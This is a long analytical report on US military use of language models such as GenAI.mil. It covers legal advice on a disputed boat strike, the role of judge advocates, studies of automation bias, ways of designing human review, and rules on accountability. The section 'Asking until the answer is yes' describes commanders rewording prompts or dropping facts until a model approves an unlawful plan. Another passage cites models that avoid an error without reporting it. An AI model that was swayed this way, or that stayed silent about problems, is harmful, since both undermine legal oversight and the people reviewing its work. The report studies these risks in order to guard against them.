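*U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley consulted his command's staff judge advocate, its senior uniformed lawyer, before ordering the second strike. Her exact answer is unknown, but a lawmaker who described a classified briefing said Bradley had told them that she considered the strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected.

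If this second-hand account is accurate, the lawyer and the chatbot disagreed, and in the critics' view the chatbot gave the better advice. But the two were answering different questions, and outsiders don't know which facts the lawyer had or whether she felt free to question the classified opinion. The case shows that consulting a lawyer doesn't guarantee a lawful decision, but it can't show that consulting a model instead would be safer.

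### What a judge advocate adds

About 5,000 military lawyers (JAGs) serve on active duty in the US forces, roughly 0.4 per cent of the total, according to *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025). They work at almost every level of command. The usual summary of the job is "JAGs advise; commanders decide", meaning a commander chooses among the lawful options and remains accountable for the choice whatever the lawyer said.

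Much of the lawyer's work is finding out what happened. A judge advocate in an operations centre can watch the video, ask the intelligence officer how anyone knows that cocaine is still aboard, and ask how far away the nearest Coast Guard ship is. A good model might list the same questions, but the user would have to supply the answers, and may not know them or may already want a particular result. On 2 September the commander had about 40 minutes, enough time for quite a few questions.

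The judge advocate can also use classified material. Rules of engagement, intelligence and legal opinions are often secret, so staff can't put them into GenAI.mil. The department plans to put models on secret networks, which would remove part of this disadvantage. Access would still be a problem, because a document on a secret network can be closed to most of the network's users.

Baker and colleagues add that a judge advocate separates what the law requires from what is prudent. Suppose a commander wants to search a village at night. The lawyer may advise that the search is lawful, but that the elders would stop helping him if he did it during a religious festival. A model can offer both kinds of advice, but if it mixes them in one list, the commander may think the law forbids a search during the festival, or may treat an actual legal prohibition as optional.

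### Advice that the law protects

Federal statute forbids any officer or employee of the Department of Defense to interfere with the independent legal advice of a Judge Advocate General, the most senior military lawyer in the Army, the Navy or the Air Force. West (2026) points out in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* that the protection extends to the judge advocates who advise commanders in ordinary units. A captain can therefore tell a general that his plan is illegal, and the general may not order her to change her opinion.

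That protection is under strain. In early 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. When reporters asked why, he described them as potential "roadblocks" to the president's orders. West, who writes for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, argues that the dismissals teach junior lawyers to keep their objections to themselves. Congress responded by requiring the secretary to notify it of any such removal, and the reason for it, within five days. In July 2026, Rutledge reported in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* that the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was leaving nearly a year before the end of his term, citing personal reasons.

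Hegseth has also ordered a lasting review of the whole military legal system, under the department's General Counsel. He says he wants reliable advice and fair military justice so that "commanders can lead decisively". Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, told Military Times (*Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026) that Hegseth has shown no evidence that lawyers are slowing battlefield decisions.

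Arguably, all this makes a model more attractive, because it has no career to protect. The chatbot apparently called an order like Bradley's illegal a week after the White House had defended it, and a nervous captain might not have done the same.

However, the statute protects judge advocates, and no similar rule protects the output of software. The department chooses the vendor, the stored documents and the standing instructions that shape every reply. An administrator could add one line telling the model to treat the president's finding of an armed conflict as settled. That line might fairly describe the executive branch's position, but it would also change the advice to more than a million users overnight, and few of them would know, whereas replacing an uncooperative general takes longer and gets reported in the news.

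Military lawyers may also be in short supply. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 of them to serve as temporary immigration judges, equal to about 12 per cent of the active-duty total. The Pentagon has lent dozens more to civilian prosecutors. One of these, whom a Minnesota judge held in contempt over the government's failure to obey court orders, said he had received nearly 130 cases in a month. A commander whose lawyer is away, or a lawyer with that many cases, has an obvious reason to try the chatbot.

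### Asking until the answer is yes

The Reddit user's wording encouraged the model to answer no. A commander who wanted a yes could describe the same scene as an enemy vessel still afloat with its cargo, two crew members trying to recover it, and other traffickers possibly on their way. He could then ask whether he may destroy the vessel. He might believe every word, and a model that accepted his account could well approve.

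Repeated attempts make this worse. If a model wrongly approves an unlawful plan in one wording out of ten, the chance of at least one approval in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 per cent after five attempts and 65 per cent after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that rejects the plan in one wording will often reject it in another, and this lowers the chance. But users also learn from each refusal which fact to drop, which raises it again.

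No published test has measured this for military orders. In the insurance disputes described earlier, rewording alone could change a model's answer. Newer models seem less sensitive to rewording, but there is less protection against a user who changes the facts, because different facts usually do call for a different answer.

People also shop for lawyers who will give them the answer they want. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers at the Justice Department and the White House advised that torturing detainees was legal, while several of the military services' top lawyers warned against it. In *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, Maurer (2026) argues that lawyers motivated to "get to yes" write without caring whether what they say is true, which is the technical meaning of "bullshit". His argument is about human lawyers and concerns a December 2025 opinion on military action in Venezuela.

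When an official asks one lawyer after another for approval, the lawyers who refuse know what was asked and can speak up. The military lawyers who objected to torture wrote strongly argued memos, and senators later cited their warnings. A judge advocate who rejects a plan on Monday will notice if it comes back on Tuesday with two facts missing. A model in a new chat doesn't have that history unless the user supplies it, and its earlier refusals stay in a log that people might never read. A staff that wants to use a model for a first legal opinion could have someone other than the planner write down the facts, and send the judge advocate every version of the question along with the model's replies.

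### Who else can read the question

A soldier who doubts an order may want advice that his superiors can't see. Cox mentions that some troops worried about the boat strikes have gone to Quaker House, a pacifist group in North Carolina, for confidential counselling. A chatbot on a government network is a poor substitute, because the soldier's employer owns it and typing a question into it doesn't create a lawyer-client relationship. The command's own judge advocate isn't quite right either, because that lawyer normally represents the service. A soldier in personal legal danger needs a military defence lawyer.

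DeLaCerda explains in *Large Language Models*, an article for the Air Force's legal corps, that military lawyers who use models have two confidentiality duties, and that meeting one doesn't satisfy the other. They must protect information about their clients, as all lawyers must, and they must keep controlled unclassified information on systems that the department has approved.

DeLaCerda gives the example of prosecutors and defence lawyers who belong to the same corps and may work on the same case. Both sides could have accounts on a model approved for protected information. If the system reused their prompts as training data, or let other users see them, the defence strategy could reach the prosecutor without leaving a secure government network. He thinks such a leak could do more damage than a public one because the military is so close-knit.

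Removing sensitive details from the prompt doesn't solve the problem. The line between safe and sensitive facts is often unclear, and a prompt without the facts of the case produces a draft of little use, so the lawyer will be tempted to put them back. DeLaCerda concluded that avoiding models altogether might often be the most prudent course. He also warned that lawyers have a duty to keep up with technology, and that as the tools improve, refusing to use them might become a failure of competence.

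He was writing about NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, before GenAI.mil existed. OpenAI's promise not to train its public or commercial models on the portal's data removes one of his worries. The Marine Corps' ban on entering personal and medical information into the portal creates another obstacle, since a military justice file would usually contain at least one of the two.

### Tools for the lawyers themselves

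Most projects for judge advocates would speed up their work and leave the advice to them. VISIMO, an AI company in Pittsburgh, won Air Force research money to build one with the US Military Academy at West Point. Lawyers often have very little time to review the bundles of slides and images they are given before a strike, so the tool is meant to read them and pick out what matters. VISIMO's Alex Heit told Federal News Network that the software would check a step against the law and then return the decision to a person.

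Heit's example was the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributed to wrong coordinates and thought another review might have prevented. The example doesn't suit a legal tool well, because everyone involved knew that hospitals are protected and the mistake was about what stood at the target. Software could catch that mistake by comparing the coordinates with a reliable list of protected sites, which is useful but isn't legal reasoning. The project was still a proof of concept, and the team had not yet settled on the right data.

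A U.S. Air Force research solicitation asks bidders for a tool for the legal office of the Air Force District of Washington. The tool is meant to sort documents, search evidence, forecast cases and use generative AI for "rapid advisory responses", with the goal of cutting processing delays by 50 to 70 per cent. On the government's nine-point scale of technical maturity, the work would start at level three, an early proof of concept, and finish its second phase at level six, a prototype that works in a realistic setting. Sorting evidence seems a sensible place to start, because a paralegal can check whether a document is in the right folder. The advice would need testing against answers that experienced lawyers had already given.

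Civilian products give some idea of the error rates to expect. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big legal publishers, on about 200 questions about American law. The tools retrieved text from curated legal libraries, and their makers had advertised them as largely free of invented citations. They still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without such a library. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so many of these errors involved real cases.

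Some of their questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, though she had joined the majority. A tool accepted the premise and added more false detail. This is a milder form of the Reddit problem, because the tool had every document it needed to correct the user.

The tests date from 2024, and the products have improved since. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that ChatGPT and three specialised legal products all scored higher than lawyers on questions about American legal research. Neither study covered rules of engagement or the law of war, where the sources are fewer and often restricted. At the older rates, a judge advocate who asked 20 questions would get three to seven hallucinated answers. Current tools should do better, but lawyers still need to look up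 each citation. In 2023 a New York judge fined two civilian lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and a lawyer who signs a filing in a court-martial takes the same risk.

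## Does human review catch the errors?

Official guidance on language models nearly always relies on a person to catch their mistakes. The Marine Corps and the Army's doctrine writers both take this approach. Pharathikoune (2025), in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, wants a subject expert to validate every response but gives no method. In experiments, reviewers have caught between about a quarter and nearly all of the errors. How many they caught seems to depend largely on what they knew before they opened the draft.

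### Why careful readers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. An officer who copies a cancelled deadline from a model's summary makes the first mistake. If she asks a model to mark every conflict between two regulations and skips the paragraphs it left unmarked, she risks the second. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that explains both as problems of attention, which get worse when people have a lot on their minds. Even a conscientious officer can make either mistake when she is busy.

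Better tools can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose one model gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, and a wary reviewer catches six. If its successor gets only five wrong but the reviewer has relaxed and catches one, four wrong claims reach the commander, as before.

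A captain who doesn't understand a fuel regulation will usually write a muddled paragraph about it, and his colonel will notice. A model writes equally smooth paragraphs about rules it has right and rules it has wrong, so the colonel loses that warning. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, makes the related point in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that a model's prose "washes away signals about who the author is". In a comparison described in Small Wars Journal, AI agents wrote mission statements that were clearer and closer to doctrine than a human staff's. A colonel who judged by the writing would have preferred the agents' version whether or not its facts were right. This effect on reviewers is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, found no study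 that had directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse.

In the earlier example of a report to Congress, the checking would take 25 hours. A reviewer who has only an afternoon must choose which claims to look up, and most people will pick the ones that look odd. A figure left over from last year's report doesn't look odd, and an exception the model left out, as in the sergeant's summary, isn't on the page to be checked.

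Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. If three people each catch half the errors independently, only one error in eight gets past all of them. If the second and third assume that the first has checked the facts, half the errors get through. Pentagon coordination encourages that assumption, because each office reads a draft mainly for its effect on that office. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A chain of offices may do no better, since its reviewers have less chance to talk to each other than a crew sitting together.

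### Tests with civilians, cadets and soldiers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large test of automation bias in a national security setting. The 9,000 participants were ordinary adults in nine countries, not military personnel. Ten times, each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

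People with the least background in AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know just enough about AI to overrate it. People changed their answers more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, though those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as allowing less time.

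Switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The fall to 16 per cent is less certain than the rise before it because there are few people at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which the algorithm was right.

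The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. The gap in switching remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. But the two surveys were three years apart, so the comparison can't show that West Point's training caused the gap.

Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues read as distrust of algorithms. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Distrust can still be dangerous, as it was in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

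The other military study found more distrust than trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, participants were reluctant to follow the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations made them less reluctant. Their caution is reassuring about strikes, though they knew that researchers were watching, but less so about paperwork, because a memo on travel claims carries no risk of collateral damage to put its reader on guard.

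Neither military study involved text, but a smaller study with civilians did. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged written recommendations from the Dutch national cyber security centre. They tended to disagree with the recommendations more when told an AI had written them. Staff may likewise read a draft more critically if its cover note says a model wrote it, but most drafts go up the chain without such a note.

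There seems to be no published experiment in which serving staff officers look for errors in a model's draft. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool, but they mainly studied what the tool adds to analysis. The gap extends to open-source intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveyed the research and found many systems that draft reports. No system in those papers fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes a traceable source for every claim and an analyst's review for errors.

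### What doctors and lawyers catch

Medicine has the best measurements, because hospitals already use software to draft notes and suggest diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

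These radiologists were trained to read the images, and most of them read them correctly until the software suggested a different rating. The experiment involved a rating rather than a page of prose, and the software's suggestions were wrong more often than those of many real products.

Three more sources give figures for written notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects earlier results on human reviewers. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a test with six emergency physicians, and *For the record* reviews studies of software that listens to an appointment and writes it up.

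| Reviewers | What they had to find | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Planted errors and omissions | Caught about a quarter to a third of each | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Clinicians with the source document alongside | Omissions | Caught 50.4% | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Six emergency physicians | One invented procedure in a model's draft | Five removed it, and the least experienced did not | *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* |
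| Clinicians correcting speech-recognition notes | Clinically significant errors | Error rate fell from 63.6% to 7.8% | *For the record* |

The physicians in the first row missed most omissions and most other errors. They found both at about the same rate, which is evidence against the idea that missing text is especially hard to notice.

Review worked best on the speech-recognition notes, probably because a clinician who corrects one usually remembers the conversation. The brigade staff who checked an order drafted from their own discussion had the same advantage. An action officer who reviews a summary of an instruction she has never read has no such memory to compare it with, so she is more like the physicians in the table's first row. The tasks and errors also differed between these studies, so the table can't prove that memory made review more effective.

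Legal work gives less precise evidence, much of it from public failures. The News' *Lawyering is thinking* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, an American law firm that advises OpenAI on using AI responsibly, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations. A public database lists more than 1,100 court filings in which judges have flagged errors of this kind. These cases show that professional duties and the risk of embarrassment don't guarantee that lawyers will make a check that would often take a few minutes. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with a model and checked properly.

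Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with a model. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse. Some students evidently accepted changes to arguments they had got right on their own. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the students had only 20 minutes for the revision.

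### Will officers still know enough to check?

The experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion, and in the Army a user relied on their own knowledge to spot the test question based on an outdated manual. Officers acquire much of that knowledge by reading manuals and drafting papers, tasks that staffs now hand to models. Majors who stop reading doctrine may slowly forget it, and lieutenants who start their careers with GenAI.mil may never learn it, although they will be the reviewers in ten years.

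Some evidence supports this worry. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images of tissue samples with help from a faulty system kept making its mistakes when they later did the task alone. A staff officer who learns a rule from bad summaries could similarly carry the error into his reviews. Washington Technology also reports a January 2026 finding by Wharton business school researchers that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

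Before the revision stage of the Minnesota trial, half the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help them combine five legal sources into a summary of one rule. They finished sooner than the other students, and their summaries were 50 to 70 per cent better. Everyone then applied the rule to a new case without AI. The researchers had predicted that the students who had used the model would understand the law less well, but those students wrote better analyses, apparently because they had a clear summary to work from.

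The exercise took a few hours, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a skill over several years. The students had already spent at least a year learning to read cases the slow way. The researchers warn that lawyers who delegate too much may lose skills or never develop them.

People who teach officers and analysts disagree along similar lines. Jensen and Tadross (2023) tried a model with students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, where Jensen teaches, and argued in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* that questioning it helped planners think through a problem. Tadross works for Scale AI, which sells models to the Pentagon. They added that "falsification is still a human responsibility" and that the method needs officers with a firm grasp of their craft. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal,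 warned that a model could become more a crutch for analysts than a prosthetic. In the same journal, Debora Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, points out that analysts have to keep judging how intelligence was produced as well as what it says. That is hard to do when they can't see where a paragraph came from.

Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, takes a position between the two in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026). He finds that a model can produce a 70 per cent product from nothing in seconds, and can bring a 95 per cent product to 100 with a lot of effort. But somebody has to write the 95 per cent product first, and that person needs to know the subject. If he is right, the officers who gain most from models are those who learned to work without them. All these writers are giving opinions from experience, and none measured officers' skills before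 and after using models.

Supporters reply that staffs use the time saved on drafting for harder thinking. A planner at US Forces Japan, who used models throughout the planning of a real campaign, wrote in War on the Rocks that the models cut the time and effort of producing a coherent draft but couldn't set priorities between competing aims. A staff that spends the saved hours arguing about priorities is using them well. The 101st Airborne brigade whose tool drafted an order in 30 minutes took about 23 hours to produce each complete order, according to the Modern War Institute, so the officers clearly did a lot besides generating text, but the figure doesn't show how much of that time they spent checking.

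A staff may not use the saved time this way. A commander who gets papers faster may ask for more of them. Burke cites an Anthropic study in which some employees admitted using AI to finish routine tasks quickly and then zoning out for the rest of the working day.

### Review designs that people have tested

Telling reviewers about automation bias is the easiest measure, and there is some evidence that it works. In the flight-simulator study of crews, participants who had heard about the problem and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who hadn't. *Check the box!* also cites a simulator study in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. Signing a coordination form might have this effect if the signer expects to be asked about a particular paragraph, but probably not if 20 other people have signed it too.

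Asking reviewers to commit to their own answer first has more direct support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Spanish members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty, with wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were less accurate when they saw the advice before judging the case themselves than when they saw it afterwards. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) fits this result. People who rarely accepted a model's mistakes tended to read the task closely at the start and work more independently, while those who often accepted them kept going back to the model's replies.

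Having a reviewer draft the whole document independently would cancel the time a staff saves by using a model. The reviewer could instead read the governing paragraph and, before opening the model's draft, write down who must act, by when, and with what exceptions. This takes perhaps ten minutes, and any difference between the note and the draft shows the reviewer where to look. Nobody appears to have tested this shorter method.

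In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's written analysis to an AI system's advice made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how often they followed wrong advice. Participants were predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, and the result was the same whether they saw the analysis all at once or step by step. Explanations did make soldiers in the Israeli study less averse to the algorithm, but that helps only when the algorithm is right.

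Software can also direct the reviewer to the original text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave some of their 206 law students legal complaints with passages highlighted by an AI system. The highlighting cut the time they needed by 30 per cent. The experiment was about efficiency, not catching errors, but a highlighted original still contains the exceptions that a summary may omit.

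Auditors often check a sample, but no one has measured the effect of sampling in military staff work. If nine of a report's 300 claims are wrong, a reviewer who picks 60 at random and checks each one thoroughly has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error, which is reason enough to send the whole draft back. At five minutes a claim, this takes five hours instead of 25. But if only one claim is wrong, the chance of finding it is 20 per cent, so a staff should check every claim that, if wrong, could lead to injury or a breach of the law, and sample the rest.

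A second model can share the checking, but it misses similar kinds of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best set-ups caught only 25 to 37 per cent of omissions from clinical notes. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) gave eight models the role of a judge and planted an error in the lawyer's argument. The models adopted the error in 2.9 per cent of rulings, but under the ordinary prompt they openly corrected it in 9 per cent. Stating the duty to check in the prompt raised that to 25 per cent. If a checker avoids an error without reporting it, the author remains unaware of it, so a staff should tell the second model to list every problem it finds.

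A staff can also test its own reviewers by planting ten realistic mistakes in a draft, such as a changed verb or a missing exception. The reviewer is told only that there may be some. If she finds three of the ten, her catch rate is about 30 per cent. If she also finds six genuine errors, the draft probably had about 20, of which about 14 remain. The estimate is rough, because ten is a small number and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove the seven she missed before the official signs the draft.

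## What rules govern this use, and who answers for a mistake?

Under most US military rules on language models, the user must check the output and is accountable for it. The rules require less of the offices that choose and run the models. Some of the rules aren't public, and the strictest public ones cover press releases and software rather than policy, orders or legal advice.

### The rules in force

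The department's general guidance is the hardest to find. Pentagon leaders issued interim guidance on generative AI in 2023, and a spokesperson confirmed that Task Force Lima would add more detail, according to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The chief digital and AI officer followed it with a memorandum of "guidelines and guardrails" on 12 July 2024. The memorandum isn't public, although CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a public toolkit for applying it. A footnote in the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells authorised personnel to request a copy of the memorandum in writing.

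The department doesn't appear to have published a replacement in 2026. The January strategy memorandum set up AI projects for warfighting, intelligence and running the department. The U.S. Marine Corps message from that month still cites the 2023 interim guidance, which is two years older than GenAI.mil.

Narrower rules cover one service, one command or one kind of work. The Marine Corps message, MARADMIN 018/26, governs Marines' use of GenAI.mil. The public affairs instruction, 5400.19, covers news releases and other information for the public. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, covers software, including code that a model writes. Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026) applies to the units of one large Air Force command.

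ExecutiveGov describes an Army memo that requires personnel to capture and manage records of every part of an exchange with a model, and to disclose their use of AI when they answer freedom of information requests. The memo appears to be the guidance that the U.S. Army (2025) issued in August 2025, which has no end date but comes up for review every year.

| Rule | Main duty | Who bears it | What enforces it |
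|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps message, January 2026 | Verify output before official use, and keep personal, medical and classified information out | Every user | It states no penalty, which leaves ordinary discipline |
| Public affairs instruction, July 2025 | Test the tool, name a reviewer, and tell the public when a model wrote central content | Public affairs staff and the heads of their organisations | The department's public affairs chief can prohibit a use |
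| Army records memo, August 2025 | Keep exchanges with models as records | Users and the owners of the systems | Records law, and the courts if a requester sues |
| Air Combat Command instruction, May 2026 | Set up procedures for reporting misuse of AI, and enforce them | Commanders | A board oversees compliance, and units can seek waivers |
| Software instruction, September 2026 | Review generated code, and record the model and version | Developers and their organisations | The record joins the evidence used to assess the software |

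The Marine Corps message requires users to "critically" evaluate any output before they use it officially, but it doesn't explain how much checking is enough. A captain could arguably comply by reading a summary twice or by spending a day comparing it with the original. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) similarly made users solely responsible for accepting output, and left misuse to be handled under existing policy.

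The rules on tools are much firmer. A Marine command needs approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information before it starts to build or buy its own generative AI. A Navy memorandum of 28 January requires commands to report every such tool they have or plan, classified or not, according to ExecutiveGov. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) confirmed that GenAI.mil was open to Coast Guard personnel and attached rules of behaviour to access to both GenAI.mil and the service's own tool, which was in development.

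### Why press releases get the closest attention

Public affairs staff have to do more than anyone else who writes prose with a model. Under the Department of Defense instruction, they may not use a tool until someone has tested whether it works for their purposes. They also need a plan to keep monitoring the tool, and must fix and retest it if it stops performing as expected.

A second plan, for the text, names who will review the output. The suggested checks include whether quotations are attributed to the right person and whether newer sources have made a statement outdated. In the U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class*, an instructor named Ragan gives students the rule: "Nothing leaves your newsroom that hasn't been personally signed off by someone."

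The instruction also covers when staff must tell readers that a model was involved. Its chart has separate rows for sensitive subjects, routine work and standard templates, but the rules are the same in each. Staff must give notice if a model created content central to the product, and the chart recommends notice if the model only edited. Notice is also mandatory for anything that carries a person's byline, and wherever readers might otherwise misunderstand. Staff must describe in the notice what the model did, state that a person reviewed the result, and put the same details in the file's metadata.

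These rules apply only to public affairs. Suppose a model drafts both a new regulation on travel claims and the news release announcing it. The instruction requires a notice on the release but not on the regulation, which applies to thousands of people. It justifies notices as a way to protect public trust in official information. Soldiers also need to trust their regulations, which they can't ignore as they could a news release.

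### Who answers for a bad order

Suppose a Marine major has GenAI.mil draft a battalion order on storing lithium batteries. The model takes the storage limit from a cancelled manual, the major doesn't notice, the battalion commander signs the order, and a storeroom burns down.

Under the Marine Corps message, the major, as the user, is accountable for the text. The commander is also responsible, because the order is his once he signs it, and American commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility for what their units do. An investigator could fairly ask whether the commander gave the major time to check the text, and whether anyone on the staff knew about batteries.

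The office that runs the portal may have contributed more to the mistake than either of them, if its policy search returned a cancelled manual without marking it as cancelled. But the message assigns that office none of the accountability. It refers users to a help desk, self-help training and a page of common questions. A Marine who spots the cancelled manual can write to the help desk, but the message doesn't require him to do so or require anyone to warn other users.

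Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the law of war doesn't require companies to make compliant products. People who hand a task to a machine keep their own duty to obey that law. A vendor's obligations therefore come mainly from its contract. Air Combat Command requires clauses that make vendors follow department policy and stop them from training their models on government data without approval, but neither clause makes the vendor pay for damage caused by a model's mistake.

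OpenAI's Joe Larson said that ChatGPT on the portal was meant to maintain human judgement and accountability for high-stakes decisions (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). That aim is sensible, and it also serves OpenAI's interest in not being held accountable itself.

An investigation could stop at the major's failure to verify and be correct under the message, but the cancelled manual would stay in the document store, where another officer could find it. Air Combat Command comes closest to fixing this, since it wants auditable logs, incident tracking, and procedures for reporting misuse or statistical bias to an oversight office. But the major's mistake doesn't clearly count as misuse or bias, because he used an approved tool for an approved purpose and believed its answer. Adding wrong answers to the list of things to report would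 help more than reminding staff again to be careful.

### Careless reliance under military law

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, has no specific offence for trusting a chatbot. *Generative AI at the DoW*, by Tully Rinckey, a law firm that defends service members, lists three existing articles of the code that could apply: 92 (disobeying orders and neglecting duties), 107 (false official statements) and 134 (conduct that harms good order and discipline). The firm gets clients from such cases, so it has some reason to exaggerate the risk.

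The firm's account of Article 107 goes too far. It tells readers that they are responsible for false statements resulting from a model's hallucination, which is true in the ordinary sense, but the offence requires that the person knew the statement was false and meant to deceive. The battery major didn't commit it if he honestly believed the old limit was correct, though he might have if he noticed the mistake and signed anyway because the order was due.

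Article 92 fits careless reliance better, because it covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that the major had a duty, that he knew of it or reasonably should have, and that he failed to perform it through neglect. The Marine Corps message helps with the first two by stating that users must verify what they use. Neglect is harder to prove, because it means taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and the message sets no standard for how carefully users must check. The major could reply that he had 20 minutes to check 60 pages, or that every officer in the headquarters checks drafts the way he did.

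Mistakes with data are much easier to punish. In the firm's example, an executive officer pastes classified details into GenAI.mil to produce a weekly report, and an inspection finds them a month later. The ban on classified information is definite, and the log would record exactly what he entered. A force that relies on punishment will therefore tend to catch people who enter prohibited data but miss those who use a model's wrong answers.

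Most careless drafting would probably lead to a reprimand or a poor evaluation rather than a trial. The message covers Marines, civilians and contractors, but military law applies to civilians only in narrow circumstances. A civilian analyst who made the major's mistake would face workplace discipline, and a contractor's mistake could lead to a contract dispute.

### Labels, records, updates and tests

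In an investigation, the most useful evidence would be the prompt, the uploaded files, the model's reply and any edits to it. The Army's memo requires personnel to keep such material. It also requires application owners to keep the records accessible, but GenAI.mil, the Army's main platform, belongs to a Pentagon office that an Army memo can't bind. The Marine Corps message mentions chat histories as a feature of the portal, not as records that anyone must keep. A history in one officer's account is also of little use to a successor who inherits only the signed order.

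Guidance on disclosure is also uneven. Marine Corps University encourages students and staff to use generative AI transparently in scholarly work, but the service-wide message has no such provision. A Marine therefore has more reason to disclose a model's help in an academic essay than in an order.

Vendors can also change a model after a staff has tested it. The model that improved within a month in the tests on rules with exceptions could have got worse with as little notice. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) ask whether the Pentagon's buying rules can keep pace with models that keep changing. The strategy's 30-day target for new models makes that question more urgent. Neither the Marine Corps message nor the public affairs instruction requires a vendor to announce a change. Monitoring would reveal one only if somebody reran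 the same questions and compared the answers.

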